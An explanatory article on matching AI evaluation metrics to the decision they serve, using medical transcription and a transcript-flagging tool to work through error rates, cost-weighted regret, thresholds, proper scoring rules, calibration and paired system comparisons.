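# Choosing evaluation metrics to match the decision an AI system supports

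## Three decisions that evaluation results are used for

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns test results into a number. Accuracy, the share of answers a system gets right, is the most familiar. People use these numbers to make three kinds of decisions: whether to act on a system's output, which of several systems to choose, and whether a test is still hard enough to be worth running. A metric that suits one of these decisions can mislead in another, and the mismatch is not visible in the number. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns of deployment decisions based on criteria that are "mathematically valid but practically misleading".

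### A transcription system that gets 95% of words right

A speech-to-text system that gets 95% of the words right has a word error rate of about 5%. This rate is the number of words substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. A hospital wants to know whether the transcripts may go into patient records, a buyer wants to know whether the system beats a rival, and a researcher wants to know whether the test recordings are still hard.

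The hospital needs to know which words make up the 5% that the system gets wrong. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER*, a protocol for scoring medical transcription, that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. In PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary care consultations, medical terms make up only 2.70% of the words. A 1,000-word consultation with that mix contains 27 medical terms, and a 95% score allows 50 errors, so the system could get every medical term wrong and still score 95%.

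Errors in ordinary words can do as much damage. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of a patient who reports some extra bleeding and a transcript that reverses the meaning by replacing "is" with "isn't". Two clinicians in their study compared 298 mistranscribed patient utterances with the true wording and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other standard metrics tracked those judgements poorly. The sample came from faulty transcripts, with an average word error rate of about 50%, so the hospital can't use the study to estimate how often a 95% system makes a dangerous mistake. But the study does show that the hospital can't judge the danger from the error rate. The clinicians' judgements were also somewhat subjective. They agreed on only 79% of the utterances before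 they conferred, and mostly disagreed about whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, report a similar gap in software that drafts clinical notes, where small amounts of added noise can invert the clinical meaning without raising the error rate much.

The buyer may not care about any of this, but needs the rival's result on the same recordings, which the 95% does not include. Even then, the ranking may differ on other recordings. Behling tested MedASR, a model trained on physicians' dictation, against a small version of OpenAI's general-purpose Whisper. On accented English full of drug names, MedASR had the lower word error rate, 17.9% against 23.0%. On the mock consultations it did far worse, 42.8% against 19.1%. The ranking can also change with the metric, even on the same recordings. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026)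 compared four recognisers on the same five hours of audiobook speech, and their ranking by word error rate differed from their ranking by character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

One system's score is almost useless to the researcher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the top systems score close to the highest observed result and are no longer statistically distinguishable, so identifying saturation requires scores from several good systems. The meaning of a score also depends on the recordings in the test. On the easy part of LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook readings, published word error rates for Whisper range from about 3.4% down to about 2.0%, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). An accuracy of 95%, or a word error rate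 of about 5%, would be slightly disappointing there. It would be a large improvement on the mock consultations, where none of the small models that Behling tested got below 19.1%. LibriSpeech's division into easy and hard parts also reflects how one older recogniser performed. According to *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), the makers of LibriSpeech ranked its speakers by that recogniser's error rate and divided the collection on that ranking.

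### What a score estimates

An *item* is one question, task or utterance in a test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, on which many systems can be compared. The *estimand* is the real-world quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. For the hospital, this is the rate of harmful errors in its own consultations. For the buyer, it is the difference between two systems on the buyer's kind of speech. For the researcher, it is how far the items still separate good systems from each other, which is a property of the items rather than of any one system.

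*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) applies the same idea to public rankings of AI agents. A single score can estimate success on the tasks in the test, success on a different stated mix of tasks, or success weighed against cost and delay. A system that leads on one of these may not lead on the others.

Inferring an estimand from a score requires assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the most common inference, which goes from average error on a benchmark to expected error on new cases. The benchmark items must come from the same source as the future cases, and they must be independent of the model, which rules out items it was trained on. A hospital that relies on scores from audiobook recordings violates the first condition, because its own recordings come from a different source.

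A *confidence interval* is a range that shows how far chance in the data could have moved a result. If the test were repeated many times, intervals computed the same way would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. In Behling's comparison of medical terms on the mock consultations, Moonshine, another small general-purpose recogniser, got 25.2% of the terms wrong and MedASR got 24.5%. Behling then redrew the utterances at random 50,000 times, scoring both systems on the same draw each time, and got a 95% interval of −2.60 to +3.95 percentage points for the difference. Zero is well inside that range, so the buyer has no grounds for preferring either system on that measure.

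The width of the interval depends on the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies statistical models to benchmark results. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because the choice of questions adds random variation. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without enough evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

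### The four outcomes of a yes/no decision

Suppose the hospital installs software that flags transcripts that may contain a dangerous error, and a clerk checks every flagged one. Call a transcript *positive* if it does contain such an error. Each transcript then falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), with its abstract cases recast as transcripts.

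| | Software flags it | Software lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error present | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives (misses) | 100 |
| No dangerous error | 90 false positives (false alarms) | 810 true negatives | 900 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are truly positive, here 10%. Baygin and colleagues compute many metrics from these four cells, and the values differ widely. The software classifies 89% of the transcripts correctly and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Only 47% of the 170 it flags contain a dangerous error, so the clerk spends more than half the working day on false alarms. A vendor could accurately advertise any of these figures.

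Prevalence affects some metrics but not others. Suppose the software always catches 80% of the dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If half of all transcripts were dangerous, 88.9% of its flags would be right, but if one in a thousand were, only 0.8% would be. At a prevalence of 1%, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate. These numbers are constructed, and Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data the catch rate and the false-alarm rate seldom stay the same when the mix of cases changes, which is one more reason for the hospital to measure on its own consultations.

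### Questions to answer in writing before choosing a metric

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) covers tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, but its advice also applies to the hospital. It recommends identifying who will use the result, and for which decision, before building the test. It also recommends agreeing at the design stage on the level that counts as dangerous, since a dispute about it does far more harm once the results are in. NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also places defining the objectives before running any tests. Writing these answers down also makes it harder to choose a metric afterwards because it gives the welcome result.

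The choice of metric depends on who or what acts on the result. If a rule acts on it automatically, the metric has to be a single number with a cut-off fixed beforehand. Experts who will weigh the result also need a score for each item, because someone who receives only a total cannot check whether the failures fall on the cases that matter for their own purpose (*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, 2026). For public rankings, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, ask that the metric be "unfoolable", with no obvious way to improve the number without improving the system. Developers looking for faults in their own system can use a narrower metric, such as the number of times it confused two speakers, because they gain nothing by gaming it.

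The next step is to define the unit of decision. The hospital files whole transcripts, not individual words. In a constructed example where errors affect 5% of words independently, about 40% of ten-word utterances would contain at least one error, and a 1,000-word consultation would almost never be error-free. The hospital therefore needs a metric computed per consultation, such as the share of consultations with a harmful error. The unit also determines how much evidence there is. In one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, a classifier is right about 7 of 10 participants, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 35% to 93%. With more recordings of the same ten people, the sample would still be ten participants.

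The choice of metric also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, plain accuracy is enough. If misses are much worse, as in screening for disease, the metric should be the share of actual positives that the system catches at a stated cut-off. If false alarms are worse, it should be the share of the system's flags that are correct, measured at the prevalence where the system will be used. When both matter but unequally, a cost-weighted metric is suitable because it weights each kind of error by its harm. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that using accuracy in a criminal court would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Yet when they had a language model sort the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences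 in 2024, accuracy was the most common choice at two of the three. The harm an error does also varies between uses of the same system. Von Neumann and colleagues note that mixing up speakers matters less in live captions, where the viewer can often see who is talking, and that filler words hardly matter to a summary.

Flores and colleagues build their own guide to metrics on two further questions. One is whether cases are decided separately or compete for a fixed number of places. A clerk who checks every flagged transcript decides each on its merits; a clerk with time for fifty a day has to take the fifty most suspicious, and a transcript's chance of a check then depends on all the others. The other question is whether the cut-off is known when the hospital chooses the software. In plain words, their recommendations come to this:

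| | Cases decided separately | Cases compete for a fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off known | Cost of the errors at that cut-off | Share of the selected cases that are truly positive |
| Cut-off not yet known | Cost of the errors averaged over a range of cut-offs | How reliably positives score above negatives |

They think the most common situation in practice is making separate decisions with an uncertain cut-off. This is their judgement rather than a survey finding, since their survey counted what researchers report, not how people use the systems. It is plausible for hospitals, which often get a model before anyone has agreed how cautious to be.

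Most metrics are averages by default, so it is easy to forget to ask whether the average or the worst case matters. An average suits a company that transcribes calls to make them searchable, because a bad transcript does little harm and the good ones make up for it. It suits a hospital badly, because a patient with a strong accent gets no benefit from the clean transcripts of other patients. The remedy is often to break the same metric down by group and report the worst group's figure beside the total. According to *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), differences in speakers, language and acoustic conditions may change the pattern of errors, and therefore how a system scores on different metrics. Averaging MedASR's 17.9% on one set of recordings with its 42.8% on another would give a figure that doesn't describe its performance on either.

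Finally, the choice of metric depends on how many attempts the system gets. A transcription system usually gets one pass at a consultation, so the metric should be the success rate of a single try. A coding assistant whose work goes through automatic checks may try ten times and need to succeed only once, so the metric should be the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that pays invoices has to get it right every time, so the metric should be the chance that every attempt succeeds. Safety tests also need to account for repeated attempts, since a person trying to talk a model into forbidden behaviour can keep asking until something works.

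## When a score triggers an action

The hospital's flagging software gives each transcript a score between 0 and 1. The hospital picks an *operating threshold*, and any transcript that scores at or above it goes to the clerk. (A capability threshold in an AI developer's safety policy is instead a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.) Lowering the operating threshold catches more of the dangerous transcripts but also sends the clerk more harmless ones. Catch rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy therefore describe the software at a particular threshold, and they can all change when the hospital moves it.

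### The cost of errors at one threshold

To compare two systems, the hospital first has to decide how bad a miss is beside a false alarm. The *cost ratio*, c, is the cost of a false alarm as a share of the two costs added together. If a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm, c is 0.1. If they do equal harm, c is 0.5. *Regret* is the average cost of a system's errors compared with perfect decisions:

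R = c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × FNR

Here π is the prevalence. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through. The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of misses.

Flores and colleagues take this cost model from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs the same whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without a warning costs more. Suppose a clerk's check costs $5 and an unchecked dangerous error costs the hospital $50 on average. A false alarm wastes $5, and a miss costs $45 more than a perfect decision, because catching the error would still have required the $5 check. The cost ratio is 5/50, or 0.1.

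In the following constructed example, two products process the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a dangerous error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous transcripts caught | 60 | 90 |
| Dangerous transcripts missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| Regret at c = 0.1 | 0.0378 | 0.018 |
| Net benefit at c = 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.080 |

A is more accurate, but its errors cost $1.89 per transcript under the dollar figures above, more than twice the $0.90 for B.

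Accuracy gives the wrong answer here because it is equivalent to regret at c = 1/2, where both kinds of error have the same weight. At that cost ratio, regret (R) is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. A's regret there is 0.029, which gives an accuracy of 94.2%.

The hospital can choose between these two without an exact value of c. B makes 30 fewer misses than A and 72 more false alarms, so B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm (c below about 0.29). People who disagree about whether a miss is nine or twenty times as bad can probably still agree that it is more than 2.4 times as bad.

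*Net benefit*, a metric from medical research, expresses the same information on a different scale. It is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives multiplied by c/(1 − c). For B at c = 0.1, that is 0.090 − 0.090/9 = 0.080, so B is as useful as a system that catches 80 dangerous transcripts per thousand with no false alarms. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals π − R/(1 − c), so at any one cost ratio it ranks systems in the same order as regret. Its advantage is a natural zero, the net benefit of flagging nothing. Flagging everything also has a net benefit of zero in this example, so both products are better than flagging everything or flagging nothing.

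Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, describe a fictional factory that makes the same mistake. It sorts electronic components into long-lived and short-lived ones. One classifier gets 75% right and the other gets 62%. The first also has the higher F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of positives caught). Yet the first loses $3.50 per component and the second earns $3.50, because one kind of error costs ten times as much as the other. If that error costs only about four and a half times as much, the more accurate classifier earns more. The same error is clearly worse in both cases, so knowing which error is worse isn't enough to choose a classifier.

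Dyrland and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable metric is a sum of the shares of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, each multiplied by its gain or loss. Precision and F1 can't be written in that form. Nobody knows the gains and losses exactly, but a rough estimate is better than none. In their calculations, weights that are wrong by as much as 20% of the largest weight still rank more pairs of classifiers correctly than precision, F1 or several other popular metrics.

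### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a transcript has a probability p of containing a dangerous error. If the hospital flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If the hospital lets it through, the expected cost is p × (1 − c). Flagging has the lower expected cost when p is greater than c, so the best threshold is c. A hospital with a cost ratio of 0.1 should check every transcript that has at least a 10% chance of containing a dangerous error.

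The rule works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning they match real frequencies. About 20% of the transcripts that score 0.2 should contain a dangerous error.

Many classifiers come with a default threshold of 0.5, which is best only when the two errors are equally harmful. At c = 0.1, that default would let through a transcript with a 40% chance of a dangerous error. Systems A and B could even be the same product with a high and a low threshold, in which case comparing their accuracy would not help a buyer choose software.

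### When the clerk has time for only fifty

With a fixed quota of fifty checks a day, the hospital no longer chooses a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed cases. The threshold is the day's fiftieth-highest score. The usual metric is *precision at K*, the share of the K selected cases that are truly positive.

The cost ratio then has no effect on which system is better. Replacing one false alarm among the fifty with a dangerous transcript saves c by removing the false alarm and 1 − c by removing a miss, so the total saving is always 1. Flores and colleagues prove that with a fixed K and a fixed set of cases, precision at K, recall at K and net benefit all rank systems identically. This is consistent with Dyrland and colleagues' rejection of precision in general, because fixing the number of flags removes the part of the formula they object to. But the quota has to be a real constraint,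 because if only twenty transcripts deserve a check, filling the other thirty places wastes the clerk's time.

If the size of the quota is unknown, Flores and colleagues recommend the *area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

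Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, show that if every quota from 0% to 100% of cases is equally likely, the expected loss falls linearly as the area under the ROC curve rises. Few organisations face that much uncertainty. A hospital whose clerks can check between 20 and 80 transcripts per thousand gets no benefit from better ordering in the bottom half of the list, even though it increases the area.

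### When nobody has settled the threshold

A hospital with no quota and no agreed value of c needs a metric that averages regret over the cost ratios it might end up with.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better. Its connection with regret is easiest to see with one case. Suppose the software gives a dangerous transcript a score of 0.8. If c is below 0.8, the hospital flags the transcript and has no regret. If c is above 0.8, the hospital lets it through, at a cost of 1 − c. The average over all values of c from 0 to 1 is 0.02. The squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, which is exactly twice as much. The same is true of every other case, so the Brier score is twice the average regret when every cost ratio from 0 to 1 has equal weight. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor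 of two when they state this result, but their own proof contains it.)

*Log loss* is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. It also averages regret over all cost ratios, but with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1. The log loss for a dangerous transcript is 0.22 if its score is 0.8, 4.6 if its score is 0.01, and infinite if its score is 0, whereas the squared error never exceeds 1. Log loss therefore suits decisions where one error is often hundreds of times worse than the other, and the Brier score suits more moderate trade-offs.

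Both metrics are *proper scoring rules*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Both also assume that the hospital will know its cost ratio when it uses the software and set the threshold to match. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if the hospital never learns the ratio and picks a threshold at random, its expected loss is the mean absolute error, which averages the absolute difference between prediction and outcome instead of the squared difference. The mean absolute error is never smaller than the Brier score, and the gap between them is the expected loss the hospital avoids by knowing its cost ratio in time.

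### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

People often use the area under the ROC curve where there is no quota at all, to compare systems whose threshold is undecided. The statistician David Hand objected to this in 2009. If the scores are calibrated, Flores and colleagues report, the area can be rewritten as

Area = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π))

This formula averages over the system's own scores, treating each one as if it were a cost ratio. If most transcripts score below 0.05, the area mostly measures how well the system would do for a hospital that considers a miss at least nineteen times as bad as a false alarm.

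Hand objected that the scores estimate how likely an outcome is, which has nothing to do with how serious an error is. A rare disease gets low scores because it is rare, but missing it may still be terrible. The weights also differ between systems, so a buyer who compares two areas under the curve may be comparing performance under two different assumptions about how serious each kind of error is. Hand proposed averaging over one fixed distribution of the errors' relative severity instead, and recommended one centred on equal severity.

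Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think that many researchers took this objection too far. They point out that Hand objected to the area only for users who set the best possible threshold at each cost ratio. Other users may have good reason to rely on it. To show how much depends on the user's rule, they tested two standard kinds of classifier, a naive Bayes model and a decision tree, on the same data. Naive Bayes had the larger area under the curve (0.791 against 0.671) and the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). They then computed the expected loss under three rules for setting the threshold, with all cost ratios equally likely:

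| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged follows the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model has the lowest loss when used with the third rule, which uses only the order of the scores. The model orders the cases well, but its probabilities are poor. Its figures imply that half the test cases are positive. Forecasting 50% for every case would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the model's 0.328.

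This is a good reason to look at the ordering separately from the probabilities, but a weaker reason to use the third rule. In its simplest form, that rule flags a share of 1 − c of all cases, whatever the prevalence. With the hospital's 10% prevalence and c = 0.1, it would flag 900 of every 1,000 transcripts. At least 800 of those would be false alarms, so the regret would be at least 0.08, more than four times that of system B. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also analyse a version that takes prevalence into account. A simpler remedy is to correct the probabilities and then use c as the threshold.

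### The objection to the Brier score, and bounded scores

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, criticize the Brier score with an example from cancer surgery in which the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. One test detects the spread in 95% of the patients who have it and correctly clears 50% of those who don't. A second test detects it in only 50% but correctly clears 95%. A surgeon would want the first test, because missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless.

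If a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as 0, the first test has a Brier score of 0.41 and the second has 0.14. Lower is better, so the second test scores better even though it is the wrong choice. Converting each result to a realistic probability narrows the gap but does not reverse the ranking. Net benefit at a threshold of 5%, where a miss is nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary operation, ranks the tests correctly, with 0.169 for the first and 0.098 for the second. Removing every patient's nodes without testing has a net benefit of 0.158, so it is better than using the second test.

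Assel and colleagues attribute the result to how the Brier score depends on prevalence. When most patients are healthy, a test that seldom raises a false alarm scores well. Flores and colleagues attribute it to thresholds, because the Brier score gives equal weight to every cost ratio from 0 to 1, including ones that no surgeon would consider. The two explanations are compatible, and the second suggests a fix.

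Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to choose a test for patients, though they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They also concede that net benefit requires a subjective judgement about which thresholds are plausible, but they consider that judgement unavoidable for anyone who has to decide when to treat.

To fix this, Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret only over a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b. Below a, the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and no patient would demand more certainty than b before acting. To compute the *bounded Brier score*, they move any score outside the range to the nearer end, calculate the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divide by b − a. With a range of 5% to 20%, the two lymph node tests score 0.12 and 0.18, and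 the right one ranks first.

Their full rerun of Assel and colleagues' comparison is less convincing. The model labelled well calibrated has a worse Brier score than the same model shifted to underestimate risk (0.17 against 0.15). A proper scoring rule should not produce that order in a sample of a million cases, so the simulated data or the labels probably contain a mistake. This does not affect the figures for the two yes/no tests, which follow directly from the catch rates and the prevalence.

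The rerun also shows a limit of any average, which is that it can favor the policy that is worse at a particular threshold. Operating on everyone is a good policy at a 5% threshold but useless at 20%. Its bounded score of 0.20 is slightly worse than the second lymph node test's 0.18, even though it is a much better policy than the test at 5%. A hospital that knows its threshold should therefore use net benefit at that threshold.

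Real patient data show how much the range of thresholds can matter. Doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a patient's estimated risk is high enough, but guidelines have set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had trained for decisions around 2%. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, about 18% lower than the rest. Their results table gives no confidence intervals, so we can't tell from it whether chance could explain the gap.

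If a bounded score's range ends at 20%, predictions of 30% and 90% count as identical, so a model scores no better for telling those patients apart. The hospital will have to evaluate the model again if it later uses it for a decision with a threshold of 50%.

Another option is to average net benefit over the range of thresholds, but Flores and colleagues advise against it when patients disagree about the harm of treatment. Prostate cancer patients, for example, may value survival equally but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Net benefit holds the value of a correctly treated patient constant as the threshold changes, even though that value includes the side effects. The Brier score fits this disagreement better because it lets the burden of treatment vary while holding the harm of an untreated cancer constant.

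### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues' survey of conference papers suggests that few researchers use any of this. Among the papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% at the International Conference on Machine Learning and 61.3% at a conference on fairness and accountability reported accuracy. At a health conference, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers reported proper scoring rules.

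The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to sort the metrics. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reread the papers that Haiku had identified as containing yes/no classifiers, and its results agreed. Because Sonnet reread only those papers, this check could not find any that Haiku had wrongly passed over. The researchers also checked "a handful" of papers by hand. They found that Haiku had recorded accuracy and the area under the curve reliably, but that recording precision and recall sometimes required judgement. They give no error rate, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the main result, because the gap between accuracy and proper scoring rules is so large.

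Sonnet's reading also suggested that nearly all the classifiers support decisions that are made separately, with no quota, but Flores and colleagues left this finding out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning from the model.

### When the probabilities are wrong or the prevalence shifts

Setting the threshold at c can lead to very poor decisions if the scores are not calibrated. Suppose the software reports twice the true probability of a dangerous error. A hospital with a cost ratio of 0.1 would then check transcripts with only a 5% chance of such an error. The doubling would not change the order of the transcripts, so the area under the curve would stay the same.

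Miscalibration can remove most of a model's net benefit. In simulations, Assel and colleagues shifted one risk model's predictions up or down, which left the area under the ROC curve at 0.75 in every version. At a threshold of 20%, the calibrated version had a net benefit of 0.072. The version that overestimated risk had 0.042, and the one that severely underestimated it had 0.008, almost 90% less than the calibrated version.

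A good Brier score doesn't rule out this problem, because the score also depends on how predictable the cases are. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example with two groups of patients, both with a prevalence of 50%. In the first group every patient has a true risk of exactly 50%, and a perfect model has an expected Brier score of 0.25. In the second the true risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a model whose predictions are off by up to ten percentage points gets a better (lower) score of 0.17. Hoessly therefore recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population and checking calibration separately.

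The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which can matter a great deal near a low threshold. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. The first forecast has the better (lower) score, but with a threshold of 5% it leads to the wrong action and the second leads to the right one.

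Flores and colleagues separate the two sources of error by recalibrating a model's predictions on the test data and computing the log loss again. The drop in log loss is the part due to bad calibration, and the rest reflects how well the model separates positives from negatives. In one of their cancer comparisons, a model with a slightly worse ordering had the lower total loss because its calibration was much better. The distinction matters to a buyer because bad calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ordering, which requires a better model. Replacing the scores with observed frequencies from a labelled sample corrects the calibration and leaves the order almost unchanged.

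A change in prevalence can reverse the choice between two systems even if neither system changes. Flores and colleagues assume a fixed prevalence throughout and leave shifts to future work. In the constructed example, system A flags 2% of harmless transcripts and misses 40% of dangerous ones, while system B flags 10% and misses 10%. If these rates stay the same while prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, regret at c = 0.1 becomes 0.0056 for A and 0.0108 for B, so A replaces B as the better choice. The two systems have equal regret at a prevalence of about 2.9%. At 1%, B is even worse than having no software, which would mean flagging nothing and a regret of 0.009.

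The shift also makes the scores miscalibrated. A transcript that scored 0.5 when one in ten transcripts was dangerous has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous when one in a hundred is. To keep checking the transcripts with at least a 10% chance, the hospital would have to raise its threshold on the old scores from 0.1 to 0.55. These corrections assume that dangerous transcripts look the same as before and are only rarer. If a new microphone or a new group of patients has also changed what they look like, the hospital has to label a fresh sample before it sets a threshold.

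## Comparing two systems

A buyer choosing between two systems needs to know the difference between them, and an estimate of that difference can be accurate even when both scores are wrong. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Run both systems on the same items.
2. Keep the other conditions the same, including the instructions, the tools and the scoring.
3. Subtract B's score from A's on each item.
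4. Average the differences and compute a confidence interval for the average.
5. Look at the difference task by task, to see whether A leads on most tasks or owes its lead to a few.

The second step is easy to get wrong with AI agents. An agent is a language model combined with a *scaffold*, the software that lets the model run commands and shows it the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each fix. With a simple scaffold, nano-agent, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%. These results give a buyer who plans to use R2E-Gym no reason to prefer Devstral-2, even though it solved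 about twice as many problems with nano-agent.

### Why a comparison can be sound when neither score is

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong for 10% of its items, so it marks correct answers to those items wrong. A system that answers 80% of the items correctly scores 72%, and one that answers 77% correctly scores 69.3%. Both scores are about 8 points too low, but the measured lead is 2.7 points, close to the true lead of 3.

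Rankings can also be more reliable than scores when the test items differ from the buyer's own cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* examines ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concludes that its scores are a poor guide to error rates on other image collections. However, models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well elsewhere. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that changes in the make-up of the test data affected rankings less than they affected scores. But the rankings did sometimes change, including when the mix of easy and hard items changed.

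Errors cancel only if they affect both systems equally. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares models on image collections before and after correcting wrong labels. Where wrong labels are common, the model that scores best on the original labels is less likely to be the best on the corrected ones. A model that repeats the labellers' mistakes gets credit for them. A model trained on the test items also has an advantage that the other model may not share.

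### A three-point lead on 500 items

In the following constructed example, A gets 400 of 500 items right and B gets 385.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

System A leads by 15 items, or 3.0 percentage points. The whole lead comes from the 65 items on which the systems disagree, which split 40 to 25 in A's favor. A fair coin tossed 65 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

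The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a paired comparison:

SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Here d is the difference on one item and n is the number of items. In the example, d is +1 on 40 items, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 435. The variance of d is about 0.129, so the standard error is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points, and the interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. The interval just includes zero, so the test does not quite establish that A is better.

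Both systems answered the same items, so neither can have got an easier set. Someone who has only the two totals might treat them as results from separate samples, which allows for that possibility and so gives a much wider interval. The standard errors of the two scores, 1.8 and 1.9 points, combine to √(1.8² + 1.9²), about 2.6 points, and the interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 8.1.

Developers often publish only the totals, and a rule of thumb is useful in that case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Here, the rule would give 1.8 points instead of the true 1.6. Wang's data all come from tests that mark answers as right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of scores.

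The formula also assumes that the items are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages, and a system that can't solve a question in English will probably fail it in Thai. Miller found that treating the 2,500 items as groups of ten made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gives.

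A buyer can use the same quantities to plan a test. The number of items needed to detect a true lead of size δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

where 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. With the variance above, detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,130 items, and 500 items are enough only for a lead of about 4.5 points. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, after a similar calculation.

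Counting how many benchmarks each system wins is no substitute for checking whether the differences are statistically clear. Miller describes two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the other by 2.5. But only Galleon's lead is statistically clear. It comes from a test with 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's wins comes from a test with 164.

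### When the same agent gets a different score each time

Agents add another problem, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. To measure how much this matters, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds at two *temperature* settings, which control how randomly a model picks each word. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts.

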